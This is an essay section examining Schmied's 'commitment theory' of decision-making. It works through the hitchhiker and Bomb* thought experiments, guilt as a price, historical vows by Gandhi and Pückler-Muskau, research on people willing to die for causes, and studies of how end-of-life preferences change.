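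Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, explains how someone can violate a decision without taking it back. He imagines deciding to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He then answers some emails, goes out for coffee, reads a chapter of a new book and reformats his bibliography. Each time he tells himself it's only a short break, or something he has to do eventually. With twenty minutes left, he has added only one paragraph and one footnote to the paper. He never decided not to write. His decision didn't settle exactly what he had to do and when, so he could always think of himself as still carrying it out. Similarly, a parent who has resolved to stop yelling at the children may insist that raising one's voice doesn't count as yelling.

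Holton's remedy of refusing to reconsider doesn't help here, because the person isn't reconsidering. Schwenkler thinks resisting this kind of temptation takes practical wisdom, meaning good judgement about what a decision requires in a given situation. The great commitment is so vague that keeping it takes a lot of this judgement. A sincerely devoted hitchhiker could still decide at the cash machine that the commitment only ever covered infallible predictors, and go home without paying, believing they had kept it.

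People need some way out of a commitment that turns out to be monstrous. They could reduce the danger of self-serving excuses by narrowing the great commitment only for situations they are not currently in. On an ordinary evening, someone could decide that it doesn't cover infallible predictors who demand their life savings, and would gain nothing immediately by doing so. Once they faced such a predictor, they would have to keep to their last interpretation. But someone who first noticed the problem on meeting the predictor would have no way out.

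### Guilt as a price

People who neither release themselves from a commitment nor reinterpret it will feel bad about betraying their past self. On one account, this feeling makes them keep the commitment. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve as commitment devices. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason to be honest even when nobody could catch them. If others can recognise this trait, they will trust that person with opportunities they wouldn't offer a cheat. Anger can work in a similar way. A theft victim may lose more by going to court than the stolen property is worth, but thieves will avoid someone they know is vengeful enough to go anyway.

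Let *K* be the amount of money that would just compensate a person for how bad they would feel about breaking the great commitment. On this account, they keep the commitment only if *K* is at least what they would gain by breaking it. That gain is $1,000 for the hitchhiker and $4,900 for a blackmail victim who can pay $100 to prevent a leak that would cost them $5,000.

| Situation | Gain from breaking the commitment | If *K* is $500 | If *K* is $3,000 |
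|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, after losing the toss | $100 | keeps it | keeps it |
| Hitchhiker at the cash machine | $1,000 | breaks it | keeps it |
| Blackmail victim after a threat | $4,900 | breaks it | breaks it |

A newsletter reader described themselves in similar terms. They would pay a few hundred dollars because their past self would have wanted them to, and would forgo a larger sum if they didn't need it to live. But they recognised "an upper bound" on what they would give up.

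When *K* is high enough, the person keeps the commitment and never feels the guilt. When *K* is too low, the attachment can be worse than none. A blackmailer who forecasts accurately will see that a victim with a *K* of $3,000 is going to pay, so he makes the threat. The victim then loses $100 and suffers $3,000 worth of guilt, whereas someone with no attachment would have lost only the $100. If people could choose *K*, a moderate attachment would often be a poor choice. A very strong one would work in more situations, but it would also hold people to commitments they had worked out wrongly.

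On the price account, a causal decision theorist can call paying the driver rational whenever *K* is above $1,000. The hitchhiker who pays is following CDT with unusual preferences, like Schwarz's blackmail victim who is too proud to give in.

A defender of commitment theory might reply that loyal people care about the betrayal itself, and that the guilt is a by-product. Suppose a pharmacy beside the cash machine sells a $10 pill that prevents guilt. Someone who pays the driver only to avoid guilt should buy the pill, keep the money and come out $990 ahead. A driver who foresaw this would leave that person in the desert, however large the person's *K*. Someone who cares about their past self would refuse the pill, just as most people would refuse a pill that let them betray a friend without minding.

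The difference between these two kinds of people is real, and the driver should prefer the second. But the price account still reduces to ordinary decision theory, because expected utility theory lets people value anything, including loyalty they would never feel bad about abandoning. As long as the hitchhiker weighs loyalty against money and values loyalty more, CDT recommends paying.

Commitment theory would still have some use as advice about which preferences to develop. Schwarz's proud victim refuses every blackmailer, including one who threatens everybody without predicting their responses and so can't be deterred. A victim who would hate to break the great commitment refuses only when their past self would have committed to refusing. Schmied's theory would then offer causal decision theorists a more selective kind of pride, but he would have to give up the claim that acting correctly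 differs from acting rationally.

### Being unable to walk away

To keep that claim, Schmied needs the attachment to do something other than outweigh the money. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, the person in Bomb* first simply says "I can't", and then mentions that they expect to hate themselves for a betrayal, which is a consequence that could be weighed against the money.

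The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of inability volitional necessity. He gives the example of a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she can't go through with it. She cares about the child too much, even though she still thinks adoption would be best and nobody is stopping her. She also doesn't want to care less, whereas an addict who feels unable to stop might long to be rid of the craving.

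Bernard Williams described something similar, which he called moral incapacity. A person considers a course of action and concludes "I can't do that", although they have the strength and the opportunity. In concluding this, they decide what to do and also learn something about their own character. Williams thought the limits of what people can bring themselves to do reveal their character as much as the choices they make within those limits.

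Schmied's hitchhiker fits this description well. They judge that leaving would be better and are physically free to leave, but find that they can't. This also helps explain how an attachment can be strong enough to rely on and still leave the hitchhiker a choice. Unlike someone whose bank transfers the money automatically, a hitchhiker who can't bring themselves to leave pays on purpose, because of something they care about, so it makes sense to call that loyal.

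A causal decision theorist has two possible replies. If the hitchhiker can't leave, then leaving isn't an option, and paying is trivially the best thing they can do. If they could leave, they may have misjudged their preferences. Frankfurt's mother may have learned that keeping her child mattered more to her than she had concluded after careful reasoning, and the hitchhiker may have learned that their *K* was above $1,000 all along. Schmied can resist the second reply only by insisting that people can't always bring themselves to do what they prefer. This is plausible in some cases, such as when a swimmer badly wants to jump from a high board and is too afraid to. But the swimmer would gladly be rid of the fear, so the example doesn't show that loyalty works the same way.

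The two accounts predict different behaviour as the fee rises. If the attachment acts as a penalty for betraying the past self, it has a limit, like the obedience in Jaffray's model, and a high enough fee will exceed it. If the hitchhiker is unable to betray their past self, the size of the fee shouldn't matter as long as they can raise the money.

Most people are probably somewhere in between. Many would never consider stealing $50 from a friend and would say they just couldn't, but some of them would start to think about it for $5 million. For them, "I can't" describes how it feels when the temptation is far below the amount that could sway them. A driver asking for $1,000 can rely on such a person whichever account is correct. The difference matters more to anyone trying to make the great commitment. An inability that a person could switch on and off at will would not be an inability,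 so it is even harder to acquire on purpose than a feeling of guilt.

### Vows treated as unbreakable

Powell and colleagues examined the writings of two men who said they could bind themselves by their word alone. One was Prince Hermann von Pückler-Muskau, a 19th-century travel writer and landscape designer. In a letter from England to his former wife, he described giving himself his word of honour, "most solemnly", to do or not do something. He did this very cautiously, but once he had given his word he considered it "perfectly irrevocable", even if he later thought he had made a mistake. Only physical impossibility could excuse him. He used this method for both small and important things, including getting through work he had put off.

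The other man was Mahatma Gandhi, who took vows about diet, fasting and sex. He had practised sexual abstinence since 1901, with more or less success, before he made it a vow in 1906. He wrote that until then temptation could have overcome him at any moment, and that afterwards he felt a freedom and joy he had never known.

Powell and colleagues find that the two men's resolutions shared three features. First, both men set their resolutions apart from ordinary promises. When Gandhi wanted to study in England, his mother feared that he would eat meat, drink and consort with women. He swore to her that he wouldn't, but she agreed only after a family adviser had him take three solemn vows. Pückler-Muskau had admitted in earlier letters that he had broken promises not to gamble, but he apparently didn't count these as failures of his device. Gandhi compared a person who promises to do something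 as long as they can to a watchman who offers to keep watch as long as he can, and so lets nobody sleep soundly.

Modern advisers often tell people to expect occasional lapses, so that they don't give up after the first one. Powell and colleagues point out that anyone who expects lapses can't see a resolution as unbreakable, and so loses any benefit of seeing it that way.

Both men also hated breaking a resolution, whatever it was about. Pückler-Muskau wrote that he would "lose all respect" for himself if he broke one, and Gandhi felt lasting remorse for compromising on a vow not to drink milk. Powell and colleagues suggest that this aversion came from the men's upbringing. Gandhi's mother kept the hardest vows without flinching, and Pückler-Muskau was an aristocrat who fought duels over his honour. If so, a moment of understanding would not have been enough to produce the aversion.

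Finally, both men valued their ability to make such resolutions as a tool for many purposes. If they broke one, they would lose that tool as well as their self-respect. Ainslie's account of resolutions relies on a similar loss. For most people, guilt alone is too weak, but this loss adds to it. A hitchhiker who would feel $300 worth of guilt and lose $800 worth of future resolutions because they no longer trusted themselves has a *K* of $1,100 and pays the driver. Pückler-Muskau also enjoyed being able to bind himself by will alone, and a hitchhiker who felt that pleasure could weigh it against the fee too.

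Gandhi thought people could train themselves to keep vows. He warned them not to take vows beyond their capacity, and told them to keep trying and never lose heart. He said keeping a vow strengthens the will and prepares a person for greater tasks. He also regarded vows as a spiritual discipline, which gave believers another reason to keep them. Someone who wanted to make the great commitment could follow his advice by keeping small promises to themselves for some months before attempting harder ones. Sun notes that people who have often broken their resolutions may have no reason to trust themselves with the next one.

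The great commitment goes against much of what both men recommended. It covers every situation in which precommitting would have been good, including many that a person can't foresee and some in which they would lack the strength to follow through. Pückler-Muskau gave his word rarely and for definite things, and then allowed himself no second thoughts, whereas Schmied invites readers to give theirs immediately and for everything, and lets them decide later what they meant. A commitment made that way would not be the kind of vow that the two men found so effective.

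The evidence that these vows worked is thin. Powell and colleagues assume that both men described their resolutions accurately. Their only source for Pückler-Muskau's device is one paragraph he wrote to a woman who knew he had broken his promises about gambling, so he had a motive to sound reliable. Gandhi praised vows while recommending them to others. Powell and colleagues also chose the two men because their resolutions seemed to work. Others may have sworn to themselves just as solemnly, failed, and left no record.

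Powell and colleagues suggest that the vows worked mainly because of their distinctive form and consequences, and less because of the men's characters. Two cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, since unusually determined people might keep almost any resolution and then credit the way they made it. A better test would randomly assign people to make a solemn vow or an ordinary resolution, and then check what they did without relying on their own reports. Even if the vows worked better, the result might not apply to the hitchhiker, because people who vow to fast or to finish their work usually still want what the vow is for. Pückler-Muskau's claim that he kept his word even after deciding he had been wrong to give it is the closest either man comes to the hitchhiker's situation, but he gives no example.

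## When keeping the commitment means dying

Prince Pückler-Muskau treated his solemn word to himself as irrevocable, and thought any sensible man would rather die than break it and lose his self-respect. Powell and colleagues quote him, but he gave no example of having had to make that choice. Schmied imagines someone who does have to make it, in a thought experiment he calls Bomb*.

### Two boxes and a visible bomb

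A person is alone at home at the end of the universe. Omega, who died long ago, has left them two transparent boxes, and they must take one. The Right box holds a glitter bomb, which will cover them and their living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. The Left box holds either nothing or a live bomb that will burn them slowly to death if they take the box.

Omega forecast what the person would do on seeing a bomb in the Left box. He put a bomb there if he expected them to take Right, and put nothing there if he expected them to take Left. His forecasts in this situation are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The person knows all this and sees a live bomb in the Left box. They have a happy life, and they will never meet anyone again or face another choice that somebody has predicted.

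In the original version, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the Right box is empty but costs $100 to take. The predictor forecasts the person's choice by simulating them, and she leaves a note saying that she expected them to take Right and so put a bomb in Left. A commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees an empty Left box, they will take it, regardless of what they would do if they saw a bomb. A real person who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake. Even an updateless chooser then takes Right, because their response to a bomb had no influence on the forecast.

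The puzzle therefore arises only if the predictor forecasts the response to a visible bomb. Schmied says so explicitly in his version. He also drops the note and the simulation, which he considers unnecessary, and replaces the $100 with cleaning. The structure is otherwise the same, and FDT still advises taking the Left box. MacAskill regards this advice as a decisive reason to reject the theory.

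### The sum before the forecast

The great commitment requires the person to follow the policy that looked best before Omega made his forecast. The two policies differ only in how they respond to a visible bomb, since anyone who finds the Left box empty will simply take it. Let *e* be Omega's error rate, *D* the cost of burning to death and *c* the cost of cleaning. The expected costs are:

- Take Left despite the bomb: *e* × *D*
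- Take Right if there is a bomb: (1 − *e*) × *c*

Someone whose policy is to take Left dies only if Omega wrongly expects them to take Right. Someone whose policy is to take Right has to clean unless Omega makes a mistake. Taking Left is the better policy if *D*/*c* is less than (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is about 10²⁴.

For most people, *D*/*c* is far smaller than that. Suppose the cleaning takes three hours, an hour of cleaning is as bad as losing an hour of life, and the person could expect to live another 50 years, or about 438,000 hours. Suppose burning to death is a thousand times worse than just losing those years. Then *D*/*c* is about 150 million. It would have to be almost seven thousand trillion times larger before the past self preferred to take Right.

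A reader of Schmied's newsletter wasn't convinced that the great commitment requires taking Left. The person choosing knows that the Left box means death, and the reader was "quite sure" that their present self would precommit to not dying.

But committing to not dying here means committing to take Right on seeing a bomb. Omega foresees that and puts a bomb in the Left box, so the person spends hours cleaning to avoid a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death. People accept much larger risks for convenience every day, for example when they drive a mile to borrow a vacuum cleaner that will save them some cleaning. In the United States, roughly one person dies on the roads for every 80 million miles driven. At that rate, the Left policy is as risky as driving about a thousandth of the width of an atom.

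The reader may be picturing the choice from in front of the boxes, where the risk of dying is no longer tiny. People also reason poorly about such small probabilities. A commenter on MacAskill's post imagined a button that pays $100 with the same one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to death, and thought most people wouldn't press it. In the commenter's view, Bomb relies on this bias to make FDT look bad, and a $1,000 fine would be a fairer test than a bomb.

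With a $1,000 fine, the predictor needn't be nearly so accurate. If she is right 95% of the time and Right costs $100, the policy of taking Left costs $50 on average and the policy of taking Right costs $95. To follow the Left policy, a person who sees the fine in the Left box must choose to lose $1,000 when they could lose $100. This is still unattractive, but it is much easier to imagine someone doing it.

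Some people may sincerely believe that no amount of convenience justifies any risk of death, however small. Their past selves would have committed to taking Right, so the great commitment requires them to take Right. Schmied suggests that these readers imagine a milder outcome than burning, since the same problem arises whatever a person values.

### The agent who takes the Left box

Schmied writes out the thoughts of a person who has made the great commitment and then sees the bomb. At first they panic and want to set off the glitter bomb. Then they remember that Omega was predicting them, so the commitment applies, and they consider what their past self would have chosen. They have always been a utilitarian who accepts uncomfortable conclusions, and they realise that their past self would have accepted such a small risk.

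They can't understand why the bomb is there, since they have just concluded that they would take Left. They shout at Omega, collapse and cry for 20 minutes. They briefly decide that burning to death is so bad that no saving of effort could outweigh it, but then admit that they don't believe this and would have been happy with the policy if they had been luckier. They lunge for the Right box and stop with their hand inches away. They say that acting correctly is "too deep in my bones" and that bad luck doesn't entitle them to betray their past self. After another hour of pacing and mourning, they take the Left box and die.

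Someone like Pückler-Muskau, who would find life unbearable after such a betrayal, might rationally prefer death, even under causal decision theory. But the agent says that taking Left makes no sense, so the story works better if they, like the hitchhiker, can't bring themselves to do otherwise.

The agent's surprise at seeing the bomb also deserves more attention. Suppose they were 99.9% sure beforehand that they would take Left. The chance of finding a bomb was one in a trillion trillion if they are someone who takes Left, and almost 100% if they are someone who takes Right. Seeing the bomb therefore shifts the odds that they will take Left from 999 to 1 in favour to about a billion trillion to 1 against. By their own beliefs, nearly everyone who sees the bomb takes Right, including nearly everyone who was sure they wouldn't, so the agent should have expected to give in and take Right too.

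In a related complaint, a reader of the newsletter found it strange that the person has to believe an almost impossible event has happened, but only if they make one of the two choices. The reader asked why Schmied hadn't used counterfactual mugging instead, where losing the coin toss isn't unusual.

Defenders of taking Left often compare the person to an unlucky gambler. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski wrote that objecting to the bomb is like losing a bet at excellent odds and then complaining that it was a bad bet. Another commenter compared it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. These comparisons defend the policy well, but the gambler can't take back the bet and the passengers can't get off the plane, while the person in Bomb* has lost nothing yet and can still take Right.

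*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) gives a closer comparison, in which an extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay loses him money and causes him trouble, so he attacks only those he expects to pay. A company with a policy of refusing is almost never attacked, but once in a trillion trillion times he misjudges it and it loses its data. The essay describes this loss as the downside of the policy. Critics of FDT judge the outcome while its defenders judge the policy, and the essay expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle which of them is right.

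Unlike the passengers, this company could still escape by paying. A commitment theorist agrees with the critics about the company's current choice and with the defenders about its policy. But something has to make a person follow the policy when a much better option is available, and in Bomb* only the attachment can do that.

### Is it possible to make this commitment?

Schmied says that whether a given person could psychologically follow the principle as far as Bomb* is an empirical question. He then says that people would still want to precommit to burning to death if they could, and that they can.

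The two statements can't both be true of every reader. If nobody knows whether a reader would take the Left box, then nobody knows whether that reader can commit to taking it. As in Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone who is sure they would grab the glitter bomb can't sincerely commit to leaving it alone.

The two statements are compatible if "you can" means only that people can make the great commitment to some extent. The empirical question is then how far it will hold. Schmied's closing advice suggests this weaker reading, because he recommends forming an attachment that is "ideally" strong enough to make a person take Left. He can also still say that the commitment covers Bomb*, even if the person who made it will be unable to keep it there. But he can no longer say without qualification that people who make the great commitment will choose as FDT recommends, because they will do so only if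 their attachment is strong enough to make them accept the sacrifice.

### Reasons to take the safe box after all

Someone who has made the commitment might still look for a good reason to take Right. One reader of the newsletter thought that people should doubt the theory at the point of death. They called this a Moorean shift, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who told sceptics that he was more certain he had hands than of any premise in their arguments. Similarly, a person can be more certain that they shouldn't burn to death than of any argument for doing so. The reader would still take one box in Newcomb's problem, even if they favoured taking both, because they might be wrong and would lose little by taking only one.

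The stakes support this distinction. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box costs $1,000 if the argument for it is wrong and gains $1 million if it is right, so even a small chance that it is right justifies taking one box. In Bomb*, taking Left spares the person some cleaning if the theory is right and kills them if it is wrong. With *D*/*c* at 150 million, they would have to be more than 99.9999993% sure of the theory to justify taking Left. A commenter on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* argued that nobody can be that confident in a decision theory.

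This is a strong reply to someone who takes Left because they believe FDT. It has less force against Schmied's agent, who already thinks taking Left is irrational and does it anyway. It also gives no reason to commit to Right beforehand, because even causal decision theorists would want to commit to Left before the forecast. And a commitment with the exception "unless I come to doubt this when I see the bomb" is just a commitment to take Right, which Omega would foresee.

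Other commenters suggested that the person might be the predictor's simulation, and so should take Left so that the real person will almost certainly never see a bomb. One commenter on Schmied's essay said this was the only argument for taking the bomb that they could follow. Schmied replied that it helps people's intuitions but doesn't settle what someone who really is in the situation should do.

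The suggestion that you might be the simulation doesn't clearly work even in MacAskill's version, which does include one. A commenter on MacAskill's post considered a person who cares only about what happens to themselves. If they are the simulation, they will cease to exist as soon as they choose, so their choice makes no difference to them. If they are real, taking Left will burn them, so they should take Right. Someone who cares equally about what happens to the real person has more reason to take Left, but if they weigh only the effects of their choice, they still need odds of about 150 million to 1 that they are the simulation. Schwarz, answering the same suggestion about blackmail, said he was sure that he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

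The best reason to take Right is doubt about the set-up. A commenter on MacAskill's post thought it more likely that the person was misinformed about the predictor than that the predictor had made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. Schmied agrees that anyone in this situation in real life should rethink all their assumptions and seriously wonder whether they had gone crazy, but he sets this aside because the thought experiment fixes what the person believes.

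For a real person, this doubt would change what the great commitment requires. Suppose there is a probability *q* that whoever prepared the boxes puts a bomb in Left without forecasting anything. A policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about *q* × *D*, while a policy of taking Right still loses about *c*. With *D*/*c* at 150 million, taking Left is the better policy only if *q* is below one in 150 million. No sensible past self would have been so confident that a stranger wouldn't do this, so the past self would have committed to taking Right. The commitment requires taking Left only if the thought experiment specifies what the person believed before the forecast as well as what they believe when they see the bomb.

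People considering the great commitment can therefore worry less about having to burn to death. The milder version with a fine is harder to dismiss. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, a 2% chance that the fine is there regardless raises the average cost of taking Left only from $50 to $69, which is still less than the cost of taking Right.

### When a ceiling is cheap and when it isn't

The newsletter reader who recognised a limit to their loyalty accepted the reasoning about Bomb* but wouldn't burn to death to keep the commitment. They wrote that in that case "my past self is on his own" and "I can't precommit that hard". They admitted that they would then very probably end up cleaning glitter out of their living room, and that this was worse overall.

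If this reader weighs guilt against other losses, their *K* is less than the value they put on their life. Omega sees this and puts a bomb in the Left box. The reader takes Right and cleans for a few hours. Compared with someone whose loyalty has no limit, they have lost only those hours, and they have avoided a tiny risk of a terrible death. They will also feel guilty if they think they have broken the commitment. They can avoid this guilt by deciding in advance that the commitment never requires them to die, because taking Right then doesn't betray their past self.

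A limit on loyalty to one's past self can do much more harm when the alternative to keeping faith is worse than cleaning. Suppose a driver finds a stranger dying in the desert with no other hope of rescue. The driver's brother is lying injured in a minefield outside the city. She will save the stranger only if she foresees that, after recovering, the stranger will go in and bring him out, at a 20% risk of death. She reads people perfectly but can't force the stranger to go.

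Someone who will keep the commitment has an 80% chance of surviving, while someone who would break it to avoid a 20% risk of death is left in the desert and dies. If the driver predicts correctly only 99% of the time, their chances of surviving are about 79% and 1%. The past self would even have agreed to a 98% risk of dying in the minefield, because a 2% chance of surviving is still better than 1%.

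Keeping this commitment requires a far stronger attachment than the one that makes a hitchhiker pay $1,000. If the rescued person values their life at $1 million, avoiding a 20% risk of death is worth $200,000 to them. They have already been rescued, so going into the minefield gains them nothing. Anyone with a *K* of $3,000 would refuse, and the driver would have predicted this in the desert.

So a person who wants to limit the great commitment would do better to exclude only certain death, rather than every serious risk to life, and still accept risks much smaller than the danger the commitment removes. In Bomb*, the only downside of this limit is some cleaning, and in the minefield it preserves the 80% chance. But a dying person could still lose a lot by it if, for example, someone offered them ten more years on condition that they then give up their life.

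### Gandhi and the goat

Powell and colleagues retell a story from Gandhi's autobiography in which he had to choose between keeping a vow and avoiding a serious risk of dying. He had become dangerously ill, probably because he had been eating only fruit and nuts, and his physician urged him to drink milk for the protein. Gandhi agreed that milk would probably help, but he refused because he had vowed never to drink it.

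Gandhi gave way only when someone argued that he must have been thinking of cows and buffaloes when he vowed not to drink milk, so goat's milk wouldn't break the vow. He drank goat's milk and recovered. Afterwards he felt he had kept the letter of the vow and sacrificed its spirit. "The will to live proved stronger than the devotion to truth," he wrote. Years later he was still full of remorse and looking for a way to give up goat's milk.

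Gandhi thought vows should be unbreakable, but even his attachment to this one had a limit. It was still strong enough that, while gravely ill, he refused a remedy he believed in until he had an excuse to take it. The excuse was a narrower reading of his promise, which a vague commitment makes easy. Nobody can say how likely he was to die without the milk, so the story doesn't show how large a risk he had been willing to run. He also still believed in the vow's purpose, whereas the person in Bomb* gets nothing they value by burning.

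### People who say they would die for something

Many people have died for a cause, and researchers have tried to measure who is willing to. One of their main concepts is identity fusion, a visceral feeling of being one with something. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* uses the definition given by the psychologist William Swann and his colleagues, in which that something can be a group, another individual, a value or an abstraction. In a common test, people choose how far a small circle representing them overlaps with a large one representing their group. Those who put the small circle entirely inside the large one count as fused.

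In *What Sustains Wars*, the anthropologist Atran (2025) combines fusion with sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. He uses the term "devoted actors" for people who are fused with a group and hold one of its values sacred. His surveys found very different numbers of them.

| People surveyed | Sacred value | Share who were devoted actors |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment, 2014 | strict Islamic law | about a third |
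| Spaniards, 2014, after reminders of terrorist threats | democracy | 12% |
| Gazans, after 15 months of war, 2025 | strict Islamic law | about a fifth |
| 613 Taiwanese likely to respond to an invasion, such as reservists and first responders, 2025 | democracy | 49% |

In all four places, devoted actors reported the greatest willingness to make sacrifices. In Morocco and Gaza, they were the only group whose average answer was above the midpoint of the scale, meaning they were more willing than not. The average for Spanish devoted actors was below it. The scales combined several kinds of sacrifice. For civilians, these included losing a job, going to jail and fighting, so a high score doesn't mean that someone would accept certain death.

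Most of this evidence is about what people say they would do. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* notes that some researchers measure a sacred value by asking whether a person would compromise it for material benefits. It reports that people who call a value non-negotiable are more inclined to endorse extreme acts in its defence, including giving their lives, but endorsing such an act in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. Earlier researchers called many such values "pseudo-sacred" because American students who said they would never trade them became willing to when, for example, the trade would save many lives.

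In one test, Atran's team offered people real money to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on paper and then burn it. Some refused, though nobody would ever have known they had written it. This is a good parallel to loyalty without an audience, although the people who refused gave up only money.

Between 2015 and 2018, his team also studied fighters in Iraq, including members of Islamic State, the Kurdish PKK and the Iraqi army. Those most willing to fight and die were fused with their comrades, held sacred values and thought spiritual strength mattered more than weapons and numbers. Islamic State and PKK fighters scored highest, and the researchers checked their answers against casualties and time at the front, which reflect real risks of death. But armed groups also select, train and punish their members, so a high casualty rate doesn't purely measure devotion. Fighters at the front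 can also usually hope to survive, unlike someone who takes the Left box.

Such attachments can last for years. In 35 Spanish prisons, Atran's team asked inmates how close they had felt to their group and its values at sentencing, and how close they felt an average of nearly five years later. Unlike other inmates, convicted jihadists reported that their fusion had lasted. This supports the idea that a person can be attached to something strongly enough to keep sacrificing for it, though the comparison relies on the prisoners' memories.

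It is much less clear that a past self could inspire the same devotion. In principle it might, since people can be fused with individuals and abstractions. But none of Atran's surveys covered this, and he thinks the group matters a great deal, writing that people almost never kill and die just for a cause, but do so for each other. *Spiritual over physical formidability determines willingness to fight and sacrifice through loyalty* also found that, among US cadets, believing in one's own spiritual strength increased willingness to sacrifice by increasing loyalty to the group.

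The last person in the universe has no comrades or homeland to die for. Their death won't set an example or benefit their past self. The evidence about fighters is more relevant to the minefield, where someone else's life depends on the promise and the driver is waiting to see whether the person keeps it. Many people who would never take the Left box might well go into the minefield after her brother.

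### What people want as death approaches

Patients who write down how they want doctors to treat them at the end of their lives are a closer parallel to the relation between a past and a present self. When they sign the document, they can't be sure what they will want when they are dying. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, with 5,711 patients, that asked the same people at least twice about matters such as resuscitation, where they wanted to die, and whether living longer mattered more than comfort.

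In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their minds at least once. Among the 15 best studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional round of questions. Some of that rise is expected, since every new round gives people another chance to answer differently. Murali and colleagues also used the highest figure whenever a study reported several, so the typical patient was probably steadier than these results suggest.

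Changes in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis seemed to cause many of the shifts. Making a plan didn't reliably prevent them. Two studies looked at patients who already had a plan. One found that these patients were more likely to change their minds about where to die, and the other found no difference.

The wish to stay alive may be especially changeable. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* started with 82 frail older people and followed them for about six months. The importance they gave to extending life was stable in only 61% of those with enough answers to compare. Five other wishes, such as to be comfortable and to remain independent, were stable in at least 80%.

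*End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* found that most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation in their current health, but fewer wanted them when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. This suggests that people want treatment more when the question is no longer hypothetical, but it doesn't show that they cling to life more when death is near, because the imagined conditions were also worse than the real ones.

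These studies are limited as evidence about commitment theory. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time* found that most research on older people's wishes involved white people living at home in North America or Europe. More importantly, the patients had expressed preferences without promising anyone to stick to them, and no one had rescued them based on a prediction that they would keep to those preferences. They were free to change their minds and often had good reasons to, so a patient who asks for resuscitation after once refusing it hasn't betrayed their past self.

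But the studies do give readers of Schmied's essay a reason to distrust their own answers about Bomb*, even if they feel sure they would take the Left box. Many seriously ill patients had thought about death with much more at stake than these readers, and their wishes still changed within months.
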